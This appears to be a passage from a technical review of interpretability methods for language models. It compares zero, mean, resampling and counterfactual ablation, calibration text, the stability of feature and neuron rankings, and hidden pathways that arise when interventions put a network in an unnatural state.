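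Quantization was much less sensitive to the choice of calibration text. With the 4-bit method GPTQ, OPT 6.7B scored 56.8% after calibration on web pages and 56.6% after calibration on random IDs. The paper states that random IDs gave the lowest performance for every model and method, but in its table, Mistral quantized with GPTQ scored 66.0% with random IDs and 65.9% with text it had generated itself. That difference is well within the variation between calibration sets.

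Paglieri and colleagues used the same quantization method on the same OPT model, but with random punctuation as the nonsense text. The model performed markedly worse than it did with ordinary text. Mistral 7B and three Llama models were not affected. The researchers suspect that OPT's extreme activations come from the number format used in its training.

The two results for OPT suggest that the kind of nonsense text matters. The sample of about 262,000 random token IDs would have included nearly every token in OPT's vocabulary several times, whereas random punctuation covers only a tiny and unusual part of it. The studies also differed in their test tasks and other settings, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason not to treat random characters and random token IDs as interchangeable in an ablation experiment.

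Calibration studies show that the choice of text shifts activation statistics enough to change which weights a method removes, but they don't show which text gives the right importance for a neuron. Calibration text only has to produce typical activations, because those activations are never inserted into the compressed model while it processes other text. Resampling ablation does insert them, so even typical activations can give the later layers wrong information about the input. A text that is better for calibration can therefore be worse for resampling ablation. For pruning Mistral, text from another model worked better than random token IDs, but it did more damage as a source of replacement activations.

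## Whether the replacement rule changes which parts look important

If a replacement text exaggerated the damage from ablating each neuron by the same factor, a researcher could still use it to find the neurons that matter most. Resampling from ordinary text does this in the linear case, where it causes twice as much damage as mean ablation. Unusual text can change the ranking, as it did for neurons A and B.

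No one appears to have ranked the same neurons using both random characters and ordinary text as the replacement text. Existing studies compare other replacement rules, and most of them rank attention heads, whole MLPs or learned features. The choice of rule changed the ranking drastically in some of these studies and hardly at all in others.

### Three ways of resampling a learned feature

The clearest case comes from Delisle and Tan, who kept everything fixed except the resampling rule. They ranked features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE's reconstruction is

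$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $z_j$ is that feature's activation and $c$ is a constant. The activations are never negative and most are exactly zero. In GPT-2, the dictionary had 3,072 features, of which at most 64 were active on any token. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something the model uses, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

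To measure a feature's importance, Delisle and Tan ran the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ at a middle layer, changed $z_j$, and recorded the rise in loss. They tried three resampling rules:

- Free resampling replaces $z_j$ at every token with a value from a random token in other articles. That value is often zero.
- Zero-preserving resampling leaves $z_j$ alone wherever it is zero, and replaces positive values with other positive values of the same feature.
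- Position-matched resampling also leaves zeros alone, and draws the positive values from similar token positions.

Several SAEs were trained on the same activations from different random starting points. A feature from one SAE recurs in another if the second SAE's dictionary contains a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. The table shows the percentage of the 50 most important features that recur, and its last column gives the percentage for all tested features.

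| Model | Zero ablation | Free | Zero-preserving | Position-matched | All tested features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 46.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 64.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 8.0 | 96.5 | 97.5 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 65.7 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, most of the features that free resampling ranks highest appear in only one training run, while most of those that zero-preserving resampling ranks highest recur in other runs. In Pythia, most of the top features appear in only one run, whichever rule is used. In Gemma, the share of top features that recur is the same under every rule.

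Delisle and Tan do not report how many features the two lists share, but their figures limit the possible overlap. Whether a feature recurs does not depend on the ablation rule. In GPT-2, an average of 2 of the top 50 features under free resampling recur, and 8.5 of the top 50 under zero-preserving resampling do not. A feature on both lists must be one of the 2 if it recurs or one of the 8.5 if it does not, so the lists share at most 10 features. The same calculation gives a maximum of 5 in Llama, 36 in Pythia and all 50 in Gemma.

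### Why the rules disagree

Delisle and Tan trace the unstable rankings to massive activations, which put most of the variance in the residual stream along one direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction from many sets of features, and each training run produces a different set.

Suppose an activation has size $a$ and lies exactly along the dominant direction. The SAE might rebuild it from two features that each point 80 degrees away from that direction, on opposite sides. Their sideways parts are large but cancel. Removing both features loses the activation, for a squared error of $a^2$. Removing only one gives

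$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2 80^\circ} \approx 8.3\,a^2$$

because nothing now cancels the other feature's sideways part. An experimenter who ablates one feature at a time would therefore rate each of them as far more important than the pair.

To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside the dominant direction. In GPT-2, this did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole features.

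They do not explain why preserving zeros helps so much in GPT-2. It is probably because massive activations hardly vary, so another positive value of the same feature is close to the original and preserves most of the cancellation. Free resampling often inserts a zero instead, which disrupts the cancellation. If this is right, the features behave like neuron B in the linear example.

Zero-preserving resampling keeps the information about where a feature is active, so it isn't total ablation in Li and Janson's sense. If later layers respond only to whether the feature is active, and not to how strongly it is active, the feature will look unimportant under this rule even if the model depends on it.

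A ranking can recur well without being correct. For example, a ranking by how often each feature is active might recur without showing what the model uses. Delisle and Tan went beyond recurrence by choosing five features from the top 50 and changing their activations to try to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". A success also required the preference to stay the same when only a noun other than the subject changed. With the ordinary zero-ablation ranking, they never succeeded in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, the success rate rose to 9.0% in GPT-2 and 31.9% in Pythia. The unstable features were therefore also less useful in this test, though it did not include the rankings from resampling.

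For the larger models, the results cover only part of each dictionary. In Llama, Delisle and Tan resampled 1,418 of 9,795 active features, mainly those that other measures had already ranked highly. A feature that matters only under resampling could therefore be missing from the results.

Neurons are part of the model, so unlike SAE features, they can't be replaced by training a new dictionary. But neurons can also cancel each other, like the negatively correlated pair in the linear case. Attention neurons are rarely exactly zero, so preserving zeros has no obvious equivalent for them. Matching positions can be applied to neurons directly, and in Pythia it raised the share of recurring features by 15 percentage points.

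### Paired prompts as a reference

Comparing rankings from different replacement rules is more informative if one of the rules can serve as a standard. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which takes the new activation from a prompt that matches the original except for the information under study. Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the park, Anna gave the ball to", where the correct answer is "Paul", the indirect object. The new activation came from the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names.

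In counterfactual ablation, the two prompts have nearly all the same tokens in the same positions, so the inserted activation rarely conflicts with the rest of the network. Li and Janson therefore consider it possibly the best earlier measure of deletion where a suitable partner prompt exists. But they note that someone has to design the pairs for each task, that some tasks have no natural pairs, and that the new activation may still contain useful information that the two prompts share.

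They ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between each rule's ranking and the counterfactual ranking, where 1 means the two rankings are in the same order. The last column gives, for the median component, the damage from optimal ablation as a percentage of the damage from each rule.

| Replacement rule | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this rule's |
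|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing it with the best constant, and resampling did nearly six times as much. Spoofing therefore accounts for about 82% of the damage from resampling such a component.

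Mean ablation and resampling match the counterfactual ranking about equally well, even though resampling did more damage. The two medians imply a factor of about 1.9, close to the factor of two in the linear case. Zero ablation matches the ranking much less well. The linear formula suggests that this is because zeroing adds the square of a component's average to its damage, and that average can be large in a component that carries little information about the names.

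Two rankings can agree equally well with a third and still differ from each other. Given correlations of 0.825 and 0.828 with the third ranking, the correlation between mean ablation and resampling could be from about 0.37 to 1. Comparing the two directly would show how closely they agree.

These results apply only partly to neurons. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 neurons, and ablating them all together doesn't show whether the replacement rules would rank them differently. The replacement prompts also came from the same task as the test prompts and had much the same wording. Random characters would change far more than the names, and could alter the ranking even if resampling within the task does not.

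The choice of reference also reflects what a researcher means by importance. Counterfactual ablation suits a researcher who wants to isolate the effect of deletion. Guo and colleagues treat the damage from wrong content as informative, so they would have less reason to judge a ranking by how well it agrees with counterfactual ablation.

### Noise instead of a second prompt

A researcher without a second prompt to supply replacement activations can add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens and use the resulting activations. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping tokens in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and used each prompt in a pair both as the original and as the replacement. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

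Token swaps have a practical advantage because the partner prompt has its own correct answer, so the experimenter can measure how far the model shifts from one answer to the other. A noisy prompt has no such answer, so Zhang and Nanda had to use the one from the token swap to make the comparison fair.

The amount of noise matters a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda report from the same work that a model can still give the right completion with slightly less noise than usual. There would then be little damage on which to base a ranking.

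A rough calculation shows why. GPT-2 XL, one of the models in the comparison, represents each token by 1,600 numbers. If these varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the vectors of two tokens would lie about 57 apart, while the noise would shift a vector along the line between them by only about 3. A decoder built for the purpose could almost always identify the original token. The noise therefore leaves most of the information in place, and it disrupts the model because the model never learned to remove it. Random characters, by contrast, consist of tokens in the model's vocabulary but carry no information about the original prompt.

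### When zero and mean ablation disagree about one unit

The average correlations above can hide severe disagreements about individual parts. A small experiment from May 2026 found one in Gemma-2-2B. The researcher trained an SAE on layer 12 and chose a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find which attention head drives the feature, the researcher ablated the layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences that each contained a repetition.

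Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head changed the feature by more than about 14%. The researcher had been ready to conclude from the zero-ablation results alone that one head drives the feature. For a different feature, ablating head 6 reduced activation by about 30% under both rules.

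The researcher attributes the disagreement to zeros being unnatural, since the head never outputs exactly zero in training. A simpler possibility, as in the linear case, is that head 3 adds roughly the same amount to the feature on every sequence, which zeroing removes and mean ablation keeps. The means also came from the same sequences, all of which contained repetitions, so they may have preserved part of the signal that the head carries. Mean ablation therefore doesn't prove that head 3 is irrelevant.

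The rules gave conflicting results for all three SAEs that the researcher trained, but the percentages come from one run on one layer of one model. The experiment did not include resampling. The researcher also notes that the mean-ablation result could mean either that many heads each contribute a little or that several can substitute for one another.

This kind of disagreement predates language models. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared replacing units with zero and with their mean activation in convolutional networks that classify small images. Each unit was a whole map of activations over the image, and they removed more and more of these units. Zeros did significantly less damage than means, so they used zeros in the rest of their experiments.

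If a network responds linearly, replacing a unit's value with zero can never do less damage than replacing it with the mean, so these networks must have responded non-linearly. Their units' values pass through a function that turns every negative value into zero, so zero is probably the most common value for many units and the mean is an unusual one. This would fit Pochinkov and colleagues' hypothesis that the default activation is the least harmful constant.

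Morcos and colleagues also reported that units that respond strongly to one class of picture are no more important than others. They tested this only by replacing activations with zeros, and the linear formula shows how the choice of constant could matter. Suppose two units, S and N, each have a weight of 1. Unit S has an activation of 10 on one class out of ten and 0 on the rest, while unit N is always near 5 with a variance of 1.

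| Unit | Mean | Variance | Damage with zero | Damage with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, responds to one class | 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| N, responds to every class | 5 | 1 | 26 | 1 |

Zero ablation ranks N first, and mean ablation ranks S first by a wide margin. The example shows only that the ranking can reverse. The real networks did not follow the linear formula, so we cannot infer from the example whether their rankings would have changed.

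### The closest evidence on neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* includes a much larger comparison of zero and mean ablation, part of which concerns individual MLP neurons. The researchers studied five models on six tasks, including addition, multiple-choice science questions and the name-completion task. For each task, they scored every neuron on 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consisted of the neurons that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They then zeroed the whole circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the other five.

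The results were similar when the researchers repeated the tests with means as the replacement values. Across 180 combinations of model, circuit and tested task, the accuracy drops under the two rules had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers scored the neurons. It was at least 0.91 for stricter circuits, whose neurons had to rank highly on 75% or 85% of the prompts.

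The main conclusion was also the same under both replacement rules. Removing a task's own neurons harmed that task much more than removing another task's neurons did. With one scoring method, the gap was 29.4 percentage points under zero ablation and 36.1 under mean ablation. For circuits of heads and MLPs from the same method, the gap was only 0.7 points under zero ablation and 1.6 under mean ablation.

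Some individual results changed more. The researchers measured how much more accuracy a model lost when they removed a circuit than when they removed random neurons, as a share of its original accuracy. Under one scoring method, this figure for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.49 when they set the removed neurons to zero to 0.36 when they set them to their mean values. Claims about how much a model depends on a set of neurons are therefore less secure than claims that one set matters more than another.

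This is encouraging for comparing groups of neurons, but it doesn't test the ranking of single neurons. The researchers chose the neurons once and then changed only the values they inserted. A circuit typically had hundreds or thousands of neurons, so errors in individual ranks could largely average out.

The choice of neurons depended heavily on which of the two scoring methods was used. Of the neurons that either method selected for a given task, only 16% were selected by both. Both methods estimate the effect of replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on an altered prompt. They multiply the difference between the two activations by an estimate of how strongly the correct answer depends on the neuron, and differ only in how they obtain that estimate. Ranking neurons by actual resampling would avoid the approximation, but it would take far more computation because each model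 has more than 200,000 neurons.

### Scores for whole circuits

Researchers can also test a proposed circuit by keeping it intact and ablating everything else. If the circuit is enough to perform the task, performance should hardly change. A poor score suggests that something important lies outside the circuit. Because the replacement rule can affect the score, it can also affect which parts researchers decide to add.

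Miller and colleagues examined this for the name-completion circuit in GPT-2. They compared the raw scores (logits) that the model gives to the right and the wrong name, and expressed the ablated model's lead as a percentage of the full model's:

$$\text{circuit score} = 100 \times \frac{F_\text{right} - F_\text{wrong}}{M_\text{right} - M_\text{wrong}}$$

Here $F$ is the logits with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $M$ is the logits of the full model. The researchers who found the circuit had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues obtained scores from below 0% to above 100% by varying the replacement value, the token positions, and whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them. A score below 0% means the ablated model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

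Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically clear when ablating whole components but not when ablating connections. In a linear model, the two rules would give the same average score, because the score depends on the average output rather than on squared errors. The gap therefore probably comes from later layers responding non-linearly.

The score also depends on whether we average the leads before computing a percentage or average the percentages for each prompt. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the ablated model's leads on the same prompts are 3 and 1. Averaging the leads first gives a score of 4 out of 4.5, or 89%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores in the real circuit when they computed the percentages first.

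They suggest that the original researchers might have included different connections with another method. In one of their tiny transformers, zero ablation destroys information about each token's position, while resampling preserves it. A neuron that carries only position would likewise rank high under zero ablation and low under resampling, if the experimenter copies activations position by position.

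### Sampling error in a ranking

Two rankings can also differ because each used a different random sample. A resampling experiment samples both test texts and replacement texts. If an experimenter combines each of $n$ test texts with each of $r$ replacement texts, the variance of the average damage is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{r} + \frac{\sigma_{TR}^2}{nr}$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variation between test texts, $\sigma_R^2$ the variation between replacement texts, and $\sigma_{TR}^2$ the variation that depends on the particular combination. With a single replacement text, the middle term does not shrink, however many test texts there are.

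The linear example shows how large this error can be. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 and normally distributed activations with a variance of 1, and the same randomly drawn value replaces its activation in every test text. The expected damage is 2, but half of all draws give a damage below 1.46, and one in twenty gives more than 4.8. If a thousand equally important neurons were tested this way, those with the most extreme draws would rank highest. An experimenter can avoid most of this error by drawing a new replacement for each test text.

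The choice of test texts may be a smaller problem. Delisle and Tan repeatedly resampled their 75 test articles and reranked the features each time. In GPT-2, the share of top features that recur under zero ablation was 5.5% at both ends of the 95% confidence interval. In Llama-3.1-8B, the interval ran from 36.5% to 46.5%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a general way to attach confidence intervals to experiments of this kind. The experimenter first declares the distribution of inputs, the distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. In resampling ablation, the distribution of interventions includes the rule for drawing replacement texts. With $n$ independent runs, the average score then lies within

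$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, this is about 0.043.

That formula is valid only if the experimenter fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will be wrong more often than the formula implies. Asiaee therefore also gives intervals that are valid whenever the experimenter stops. One version becomes narrower when the scores vary little. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, this version needed 102 runs to establish that restoring the circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's original behaviour on average, while a simpler version needed 1,875.

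The intervals also show when a ranking isn't justified. A circuit of 3 heads recovered 96.4% of the behaviour and one of 7 heads recovered 95.9%, but after 2,000 runs each figure was still uncertain by about half a percentage point. Asiaee recommends comparing two candidates on the same inputs with the same interventions, because much of the random variation then cancels. For two neurons, this would mean using the same pairs of test text and replacement text.

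Ranking many neurons requires a further correction, because some will score highly by chance. The simplest correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of neurons. The formula requires about 18,000 runs to estimate one neuron's average score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Estimating the scores of all 131,072 attention neurons in Mistral 7B this precisely, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within the margin, requires about 77,000 runs per neuron, or about ten billion in total. Confidence intervals that account for variance would reduce this number, as would dropping clearly unimportant neurons early. But a single neuron's effect may well be smaller than 0.01, and measuring it would then require more runs.

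Loss has no upper limit, so an experimenter who wants these guarantees has to cap it or use accuracy instead. Asiaee thinks capping is often acceptable, since extreme values may only reflect unnatural interventions. In resampling ablation, however, a cap changes the quantity measured and could reduce the damage from some neurons more than from others.

A confidence interval can't show whether the experimenter chose the right replacement text. In Asiaee's tests on a network that reads handwritten digits, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time when the intervention swapped a tenth of the hidden values, and 69% when it swapped half. Both figures are precise, but they measure agreement under different interventions. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions, which for a study of neurons could mean several kinds of replacement text.

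An experimenter who compares neuron rankings from two kinds of text should also rank the neurons twice with each kind, using fresh replacements the second time. Suppose two rankings from ordinary text correlate at only 0.7, and so do two rankings from random characters. Even if both kinds of text would give the same ranking when averaged over many replacements, a single ranking from one should correlate at only about 0.7 with a single ranking from the other. An observed correlation of 0.65 would therefore be little evidence that the choice of text matters, whereas 0.2 would be strong evidence.

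## When replacement puts the network in an unnatural state

Resampling ablation can put a network into an unnatural state in two ways. First, the replacement text may be unnatural and give the chosen neurons values they rarely or never take on ordinary text. Second, even when both texts are ordinary, the ablated run combines some activations from one text with the rest from the other, and that combination may never occur when the model reads a single text. Replacement text made of random characters causes both problems, while another page from the same collection causes only the second.

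Both problems can add to spoofing, because training gave the later layers no reason to respond sensibly to states they never met.

### How two natural states combine into an unnatural one

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that mixing neuron values from different inputs is a problem for almost any network. Their proof concerns coordinate patching, which, like resampling ablation, overwrites some of a layer's neurons with their values from another input.

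Their simplest case is a layer with two neurons whose natural states fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. One natural state lies at the right edge of the disc, at $c + (r, 0)$, and another at the top edge, at $c + (0, r)$. If the experimenter takes the first neuron's value from the right-hand state and keeps the second neuron's value from the top one, the result is $c + (r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

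$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\, r$$

which is about 41% too far out, even though each neuron has a value that it takes naturally.

The proof shows only that some patches leave the disc. If the experimenter drew both states uniformly from the disc, about 9.5% of patches would land outside it. This share depends heavily on the shape of the set of natural states. If the natural states lay only on the circle itself, nearly every patch would miss it, with half landing outside and half inside.

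Grant and colleagues also work out which shapes are exempt. Patching never produces an unnatural state if the natural states include every combination of the values that the neurons can take individually. No other shape has this property, for the following reason:

1. Assume that patching never leaves the set of natural states, and choose any naturally occurring value for each neuron.
2. Start from a natural state in which neuron 1 has its chosen value.
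3. Patch in neuron 2's chosen value from a natural state that has it. By assumption, the result is also natural.
4. Continue through all the neurons. The final state has every chosen value and is still natural, so the set contains every combination.

If the set is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two natural states stays inside it, it must be a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. Sets that are not convex can also qualify, such as when two neurons are each always +3 or −3 and all four combinations occur.

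Even when the possible activations form a box, so that every combination within it is possible, replacement can produce an uncommon one. Suppose two neurons' activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. On natural text, the difference between the activations has a standard deviation of 0.45. Replacing one activation with its value from an unrelated text raises that standard deviation to 1.41.

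If two neurons take their values from the same replacement text, that pair stays natural, but both may conflict with the neurons the experimenter left alone. When Pochinkov and colleagues overwrote a random half of the attention neurons, about half of all pairs combined a new value with an old one. When they overwrote 90%, only 18% of pairs did, yet the loss was much higher. Mixing among the attention neurons is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for that further rise.

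### What Grant and colleagues measured

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move real models from their natural states. Mean-difference patching adds to a state the average difference between two conditions. Reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder replaces a state with the autoencoder's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping the values along it between two inputs' states also swaps the model's answers. The researchers tested the first two on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and DAS on a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model.

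Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered states using the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered states were further from natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other. They add that this does not make the methods invalid.

None of the three is resampling ablation, and none of the measurements used nonsense text. The proof covers replacing individual neurons, but the measurements don't show how far this typically moves a state. An experimenter could measure that distance with ordinary replacement text and then with random characters. The distance with ordinary text would come from mixing alone, and any increase with random characters would come from the strangeness of the text.

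### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state does not always distort an experiment. Grant and colleagues call divergence from natural states harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute. In the simplest case, the replacement adds a change $v$ to the activation $h$, and the next weight matrix $W$ maps $v$ to zero, so $W(h + v) = Wh$. A change can also be harmless if later layers depend only on a signal's sign. If that signal normally rises and falls with a second one, changing only the first from 5 to 2 may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because the signal is still positive.

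Pernicious divergence changes the output through a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. In one of their examples, a unit computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

and is zero on every natural state. The experimenter tries to turn a class B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A by adding the difference between the two class averages. This gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit's value is 0.5. The network now answers A, as the experimenter hoped, but only because of a unit that real A inputs never activate.

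Another of their examples applies directly to single neurons. The network's answer depends on the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4)$$

and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal on natural inputs, so they cancel. The natural state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives $y = 1$, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives $y = -1$. If the experimenter overwrites only $h_2$ in the first state with its value from the second, the result is (1, 3, 1, 1). Now $y = -1$, and the answer flips. Like the negatively correlated pair in the linear case, $h_1$ and $h_2$ would each look important in a resampling experiment, although together they never affect the answer on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

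Whether the divergence is harmful depends on what the experimenter concludes. Changing $h_2$ alone would change the answer, even though the network does not use $h_2$ to choose between answers. Resampling ablation is much better evidence for claims about the effect of changing a neuron than for claims about how the network uses it.

The same patch can also be harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in many contexts, although no one can test them all. Resampling ablation usually averages over many test texts, but the average can obscure a few contexts in which a hidden pathway caused most of the damage.

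### The dispute over dormant pathways

Before Grant and colleagues wrote about hidden pathways, researchers already disagreed about how common they are. According to Liu and Chen's *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that patching a direction in a layer's activations can succeed through a dormant pathway. In 2024, Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice.

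A state made of two numbers, $x$ and $z$, shows how this can happen. Suppose $x$ is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. Suppose $z$ is 0 on every natural input, but later layers respond to it. Swapping either number alone between two inputs doesn't change the output. But swapping the states' values along the diagonal direction between $x$ and $z$ changes the state from (1, 0) to (0, −1). Because the two inputs differ in $x$, the swap changes $z$, and later layers respond to that change.

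If a single neuron is 0 on all ordinary text, resampling it from ordinary text only replaces one 0 with another. Resampling it from random characters could put the network in an unnatural state, if those characters activate the neuron. This is a reason to be more suspicious of nonsense text than of ordinary text, even if the two raise the loss by the same amount.

### Planted pathways

In an unaltered model, no one knows which successful interventions worked through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen solved this by planting their own pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their two tasks, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that".

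Each planted unit reads one direction $u$ of the input $x$ to a later MLP and computes

$$a = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value that $u \cdot x$ reaches on any of their prompts, so the unit is inactive on all of them and does not affect the model's decisions. An intervention that pushes $u \cdot x$ above $b$ activates the unit, which then influences the answer or some other output.

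The researchers ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, which differed in model, task, layer, type of pathway and random seed. An intervention counted as successful if it made the model give the answer that belonged to the other prompt. To check whether a success was genuine, the researchers compared the model's decision with the planted pathways on and off. If the decision flipped when the pathways were off, the success had come from the wrong mechanism.

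Liu and Chen then tested whether various measures could pick out these wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect measure scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher value.

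An obvious candidate is the distance between the altered state and natural states. Liu and Chen measured the distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted through the 30 nearest ones (local PCA). On the "he" or "she" task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on any task.

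According to Liu and Chen, this is probably because a planted pathway can change the decision after a small, ordinary-looking shift, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Distance also can't distinguish changes that affect later layers from changes that don't. In a small artificial network, thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful cases also flagged at least 93% of the harmless ones.

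Distance from natural states was more useful when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions and asked whether a planted pathway supplied most of the model's preference for its answer. The local-PCA distance then scored between 0.53 and 0.84. Ablation experiments are closer to this case because they don't select runs by their answer, so distance could still serve as a rough warning.

### A test on the later layers

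Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the usual range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer.
2. Perform the intervention and note the model's answer.
3. Repeat the intervention, but keep every later MLP neuron within its usual range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

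Clamping neurons to their usual ranges will remove much of the preference if it depends on neurons outside those ranges, but should change little if the intervention worked through the model's normal mechanism.

The test worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. This is partly by design, because clamping a pathway made of new, normally silent units nearly switches it off, and Liu and Chen determined the correct answer by switching the pathway off.

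The harder case is a pathway that spreads its influence over 128 existing neurons and keeps each one within its usual range, so that only their combination is unnatural. For this case, Liu and Chen added a step that first moves each layer's activations toward similar natural ones. The table shows AUROCs on the "he" or "she" task. "Inside" marks the 128-neuron case, and "outside" marks a pathway that pushes 64 neurons beyond their usual ranges.

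| Model | Neurons' usual range | Nearest-neighbour distance | Clamping | Clamping with added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Outside | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 small | Inside | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Outside | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Inside | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Outside | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Inside | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
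| Qwen2.5-7B | Outside | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inside | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The added step helped considerably in the two Pythia models, but neither version worked reliably in GPT-2 or Qwen on this task. This weakness matters for resampling from ordinary text, because it also combines individually normal values. The test covers only MLP neurons at the last token position, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

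Methods that search for an effective intervention were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the same task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, between 81% and 100% of its successes came mainly from those pathways. In GPT-2, they reduced this share from nearly all to under 5% by penalizing interventions that caused unnatural activity in later layers.

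Resampling ablation doesn't search for anything, so it should be less prone to this problem than optimal ablation. A similar penalty might help optimal ablation, though Liu and Chen did not test one on ablation.

### How often it happens in unaltered models

Planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of any standard type depended on neurons taking values outside their usual ranges. In Qwen, none did. The standard types included full patches, which copy a layer's whole state at one position from a partner prompt.

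Liu and Chen also prevented DAS from using the directions along which natural states vary most, to see whether it would use hidden pathways. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded only the most prominent of these directions and the one DAS originally found, it still succeeded fairly often. None of its 2,232 successes depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. They think the genuine signal probably extends beyond a few directions, and cite Wu and colleagues' reply in support.

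Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. Under the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on unusual activity, as did 10 of 71 on the "he" or "she" task. All of these cases involved patches at the last token. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates because they cannot confirm that the mechanism was wrong in an unaltered model.

The low rates elsewhere are evidence against frequent hidden pathways, but only against those the test can detect. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it detected 80% to 94% of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when neurons left their usual ranges, but at most 2.6% when neurons stayed within them.

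These results apply only indirectly to neuron ablation. The studies tested whether a patch produced an expected answer for the right reason, whereas an ablation experiment has no expected answer and measures only the loss. A hidden pathway could raise the loss by favouring a wrong token, or lower it by happening to favour the right one. The studies also used small interventions and matched prompts, so the low rates they found may not hold for an experiment that overwrites half of all attention neurons with values from random characters.

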